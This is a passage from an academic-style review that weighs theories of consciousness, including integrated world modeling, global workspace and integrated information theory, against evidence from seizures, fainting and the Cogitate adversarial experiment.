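Adam Safron's theory includes both kinds of coherence. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* (Safron, 2020) combines integrated information theory and global workspace theory with the idea that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to keep the body in a stable state. In his view, consciousness is what it feels like to be a model of the world that belongs to a creature with a body. He holds that this model has to be coherent in space, time, and cause and effect. If you drop a cup, for example, you expect it to fall from where your hand was, land a moment later, and make a noise because it landed.

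Safron and colleagues propose that synchrony among neurons produces this model. In their account, groups of cells form temporary synchronous patterns called self-organising harmonic modes. Alpha-rhythm patterns, mostly towards the back of the brain, would combine input from the senses into one scene. Slower theta patterns would bring in the frontal lobes and allow planning and deliberate control.

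Their paper does not discuss seizures, but they bear on its proposal about synchrony. Strasbourg rats have seizures at 5 to 11 cycles a second, a range that includes much of theta and alpha, and they stop responding almost completely. Synchrony at the right frequency is therefore not enough for awareness. Safron could reply that he also requires the patterns to be temporary, to form at several scales and to take in information from the senses and the body, whereas a seizure imposes one rhythm that hardly responds to anything. The theory would be easier to test if it specified how long a pattern can last, or how far it can spread, before it stops supporting a model of the world.

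*The why of the phenomenal aspect of consciousness* accepts that a theory should consider how a system interacts with the world, but points out that Safron's framework for prediction assumes the boundary between self and world without explaining it. This conceptual objection matters less for fainting and seizures, which interrupt experience in people who already have that boundary.

### The Cogitate test

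Direct tests between theories of consciousness have rarely included seizures or faints. The largest such test studied normal perception. Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with a neutral group, the Cogitate consortium, and agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity with fMRI, MEG or electrodes that patients already had in the brain. The results appeared in 2025 in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

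Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas in the posterior cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image. The consortium did not find this sustained synchrony, but it did find that activity in the visual areas lasted as long as the image, and that synchrony between early visual areas and frontal areas depended on what the person was seeing.

One of workspace theory's predictions also failed. Its supporters expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite again when the image disappeared, because the contents of consciousness had changed, but it generally did not. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive equipment cannot explain this, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared and other areas responded when it disappeared. The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory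 have published their own interpretation.

Absence seizures show that people can have widespread synchrony without apparent awareness. The Cogitate result complements this by suggesting that people can go on seeing something without lasting synchrony in the area where integrated information theory expected it. The evidence is limited because electrodes inside the skull cover only the places that doctors needed to examine, not the whole posterior cortex. Supporters of the theory can also argue that synchrony was only a stand-in for Φ, but they had agreed to the stand-in beforehand, so the failed prediction should still be some evidence against the theory.

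All the participants were conscious throughout, and the experiment was about what they were conscious of. A theory could be wrong about that and still be right about why people lose awareness in a seizure. Safron and colleagues suggest that both theories are partly right, with the posterior cortex supporting experience itself and a wider network that includes the frontal lobes letting people use and report it. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to compare the two theories again in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record far more neurons (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

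### Observations that separate the theories

Most of the evidence from fainting and seizures fits several theories at once.

| Observation | Theories that can accommodate it | Claim that it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| People lose awareness when the brain's blood supply fails | All of them | None |
| Children stop responding while much of the cortex shares one rhythm | All except the simplest synchrony and field theories | More synchrony, or a stronger field, means more awareness |
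| Two women stay alert during bursts of spike-and-wave | All, if the discharge left enough of the brain free | The rhythm alone ends awareness |
| Stimulating the thalamus helps some patients respond during seizures | All, since each can treat the thalamus as a switch | None |
| People keep seeing an image without sustained synchrony in the posterior cortex | The global workspace and others that do not require it | Awareness needs lasting synchrony there |

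El Youssef and colleagues write that the loss of complexity in their patients fits information theories, theories based on signals looping between areas, and global workspace theory. The loss within each area fits the first two, and its spread beyond the temporal lobes fits the third.

The workspace theory and integrated information theory overlap because both require the brain to combine information from areas with different functions, as Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) point out in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*. In the workspace theory, combining information is a step towards broadcasting it, whereas integrated information theory holds that this integration is consciousness itself.

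Luppi and colleagues' method could improve on the synchrony measures used in seizures. It separates redundant information, which two brain areas both carry, from synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. For example, most of what you see with one eye you also see with the other, but you need both to judge depth from the difference between their views. Luppi and colleagues report that ordinary correlations between brain areas mostly reflect redundancy. In 15 volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol and 22 patients with severe brain injuries, they found that the brain's main synergistic areas integrated less information when people were unconscious.

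They did not study seizures. If the excess synchrony in temporal lobe seizures is mostly redundancy, synergy should fall as correlation rises. Finding this would support Bartolomei and Naccache's explanation much better than correlation alone does, but it would not favour workspace theory over integrated information theory, since both predict it.

Comparing seizures in the front and back of the brain would be a better way to test the workspace theory against integrated information theory. The prefrontal cortex is central to the workspace theory, whereas supporters of integrated information theory expect experience to depend mainly on the posterior cortex. If a seizure disabled the prefrontal cortex on both sides but left the back of the brain working normally, the workspace theory predicts that the person would lose awareness, while integrated information theory predicts that they would still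 see and hear, perhaps without being able to say so.

Vuilleumier's four patients give a hint of how such a comparison could turn out. The two women, whose discharges were near the midline of the frontal lobes, stayed alert, while the two girls, whose discharges were further to the sides, retained nothing. This fits the workspace theory, because Luppi's team found the areas that broadcast information mainly in the executive control network, especially towards the sides of the prefrontal cortex. But a supporter of the posterior view can say that the girls heard the digits and could not retain them. Neither a memory test nor a request to press a button can decide between these explanations, because both tasks depend on the frontal lobes. Researchers would need to measure how the posterior cortex responds to different images while the frontal discharge continues.

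The theories also differ on whether a brain could be conscious while its neurons are silent but still able to respond. Integrated information theory allows this, but the workspace theory does not, because neurons have to fire to broadcast anything. Researchers cannot use an ordinary faint to test this, because the neurons stop firing and become unable to respond at nearly the same time. Even if researchers could quieten a healthy cortex without making it less responsive, they would have to rely on the person's memory of the interval, and a brain that was not firing would probably have stored none.
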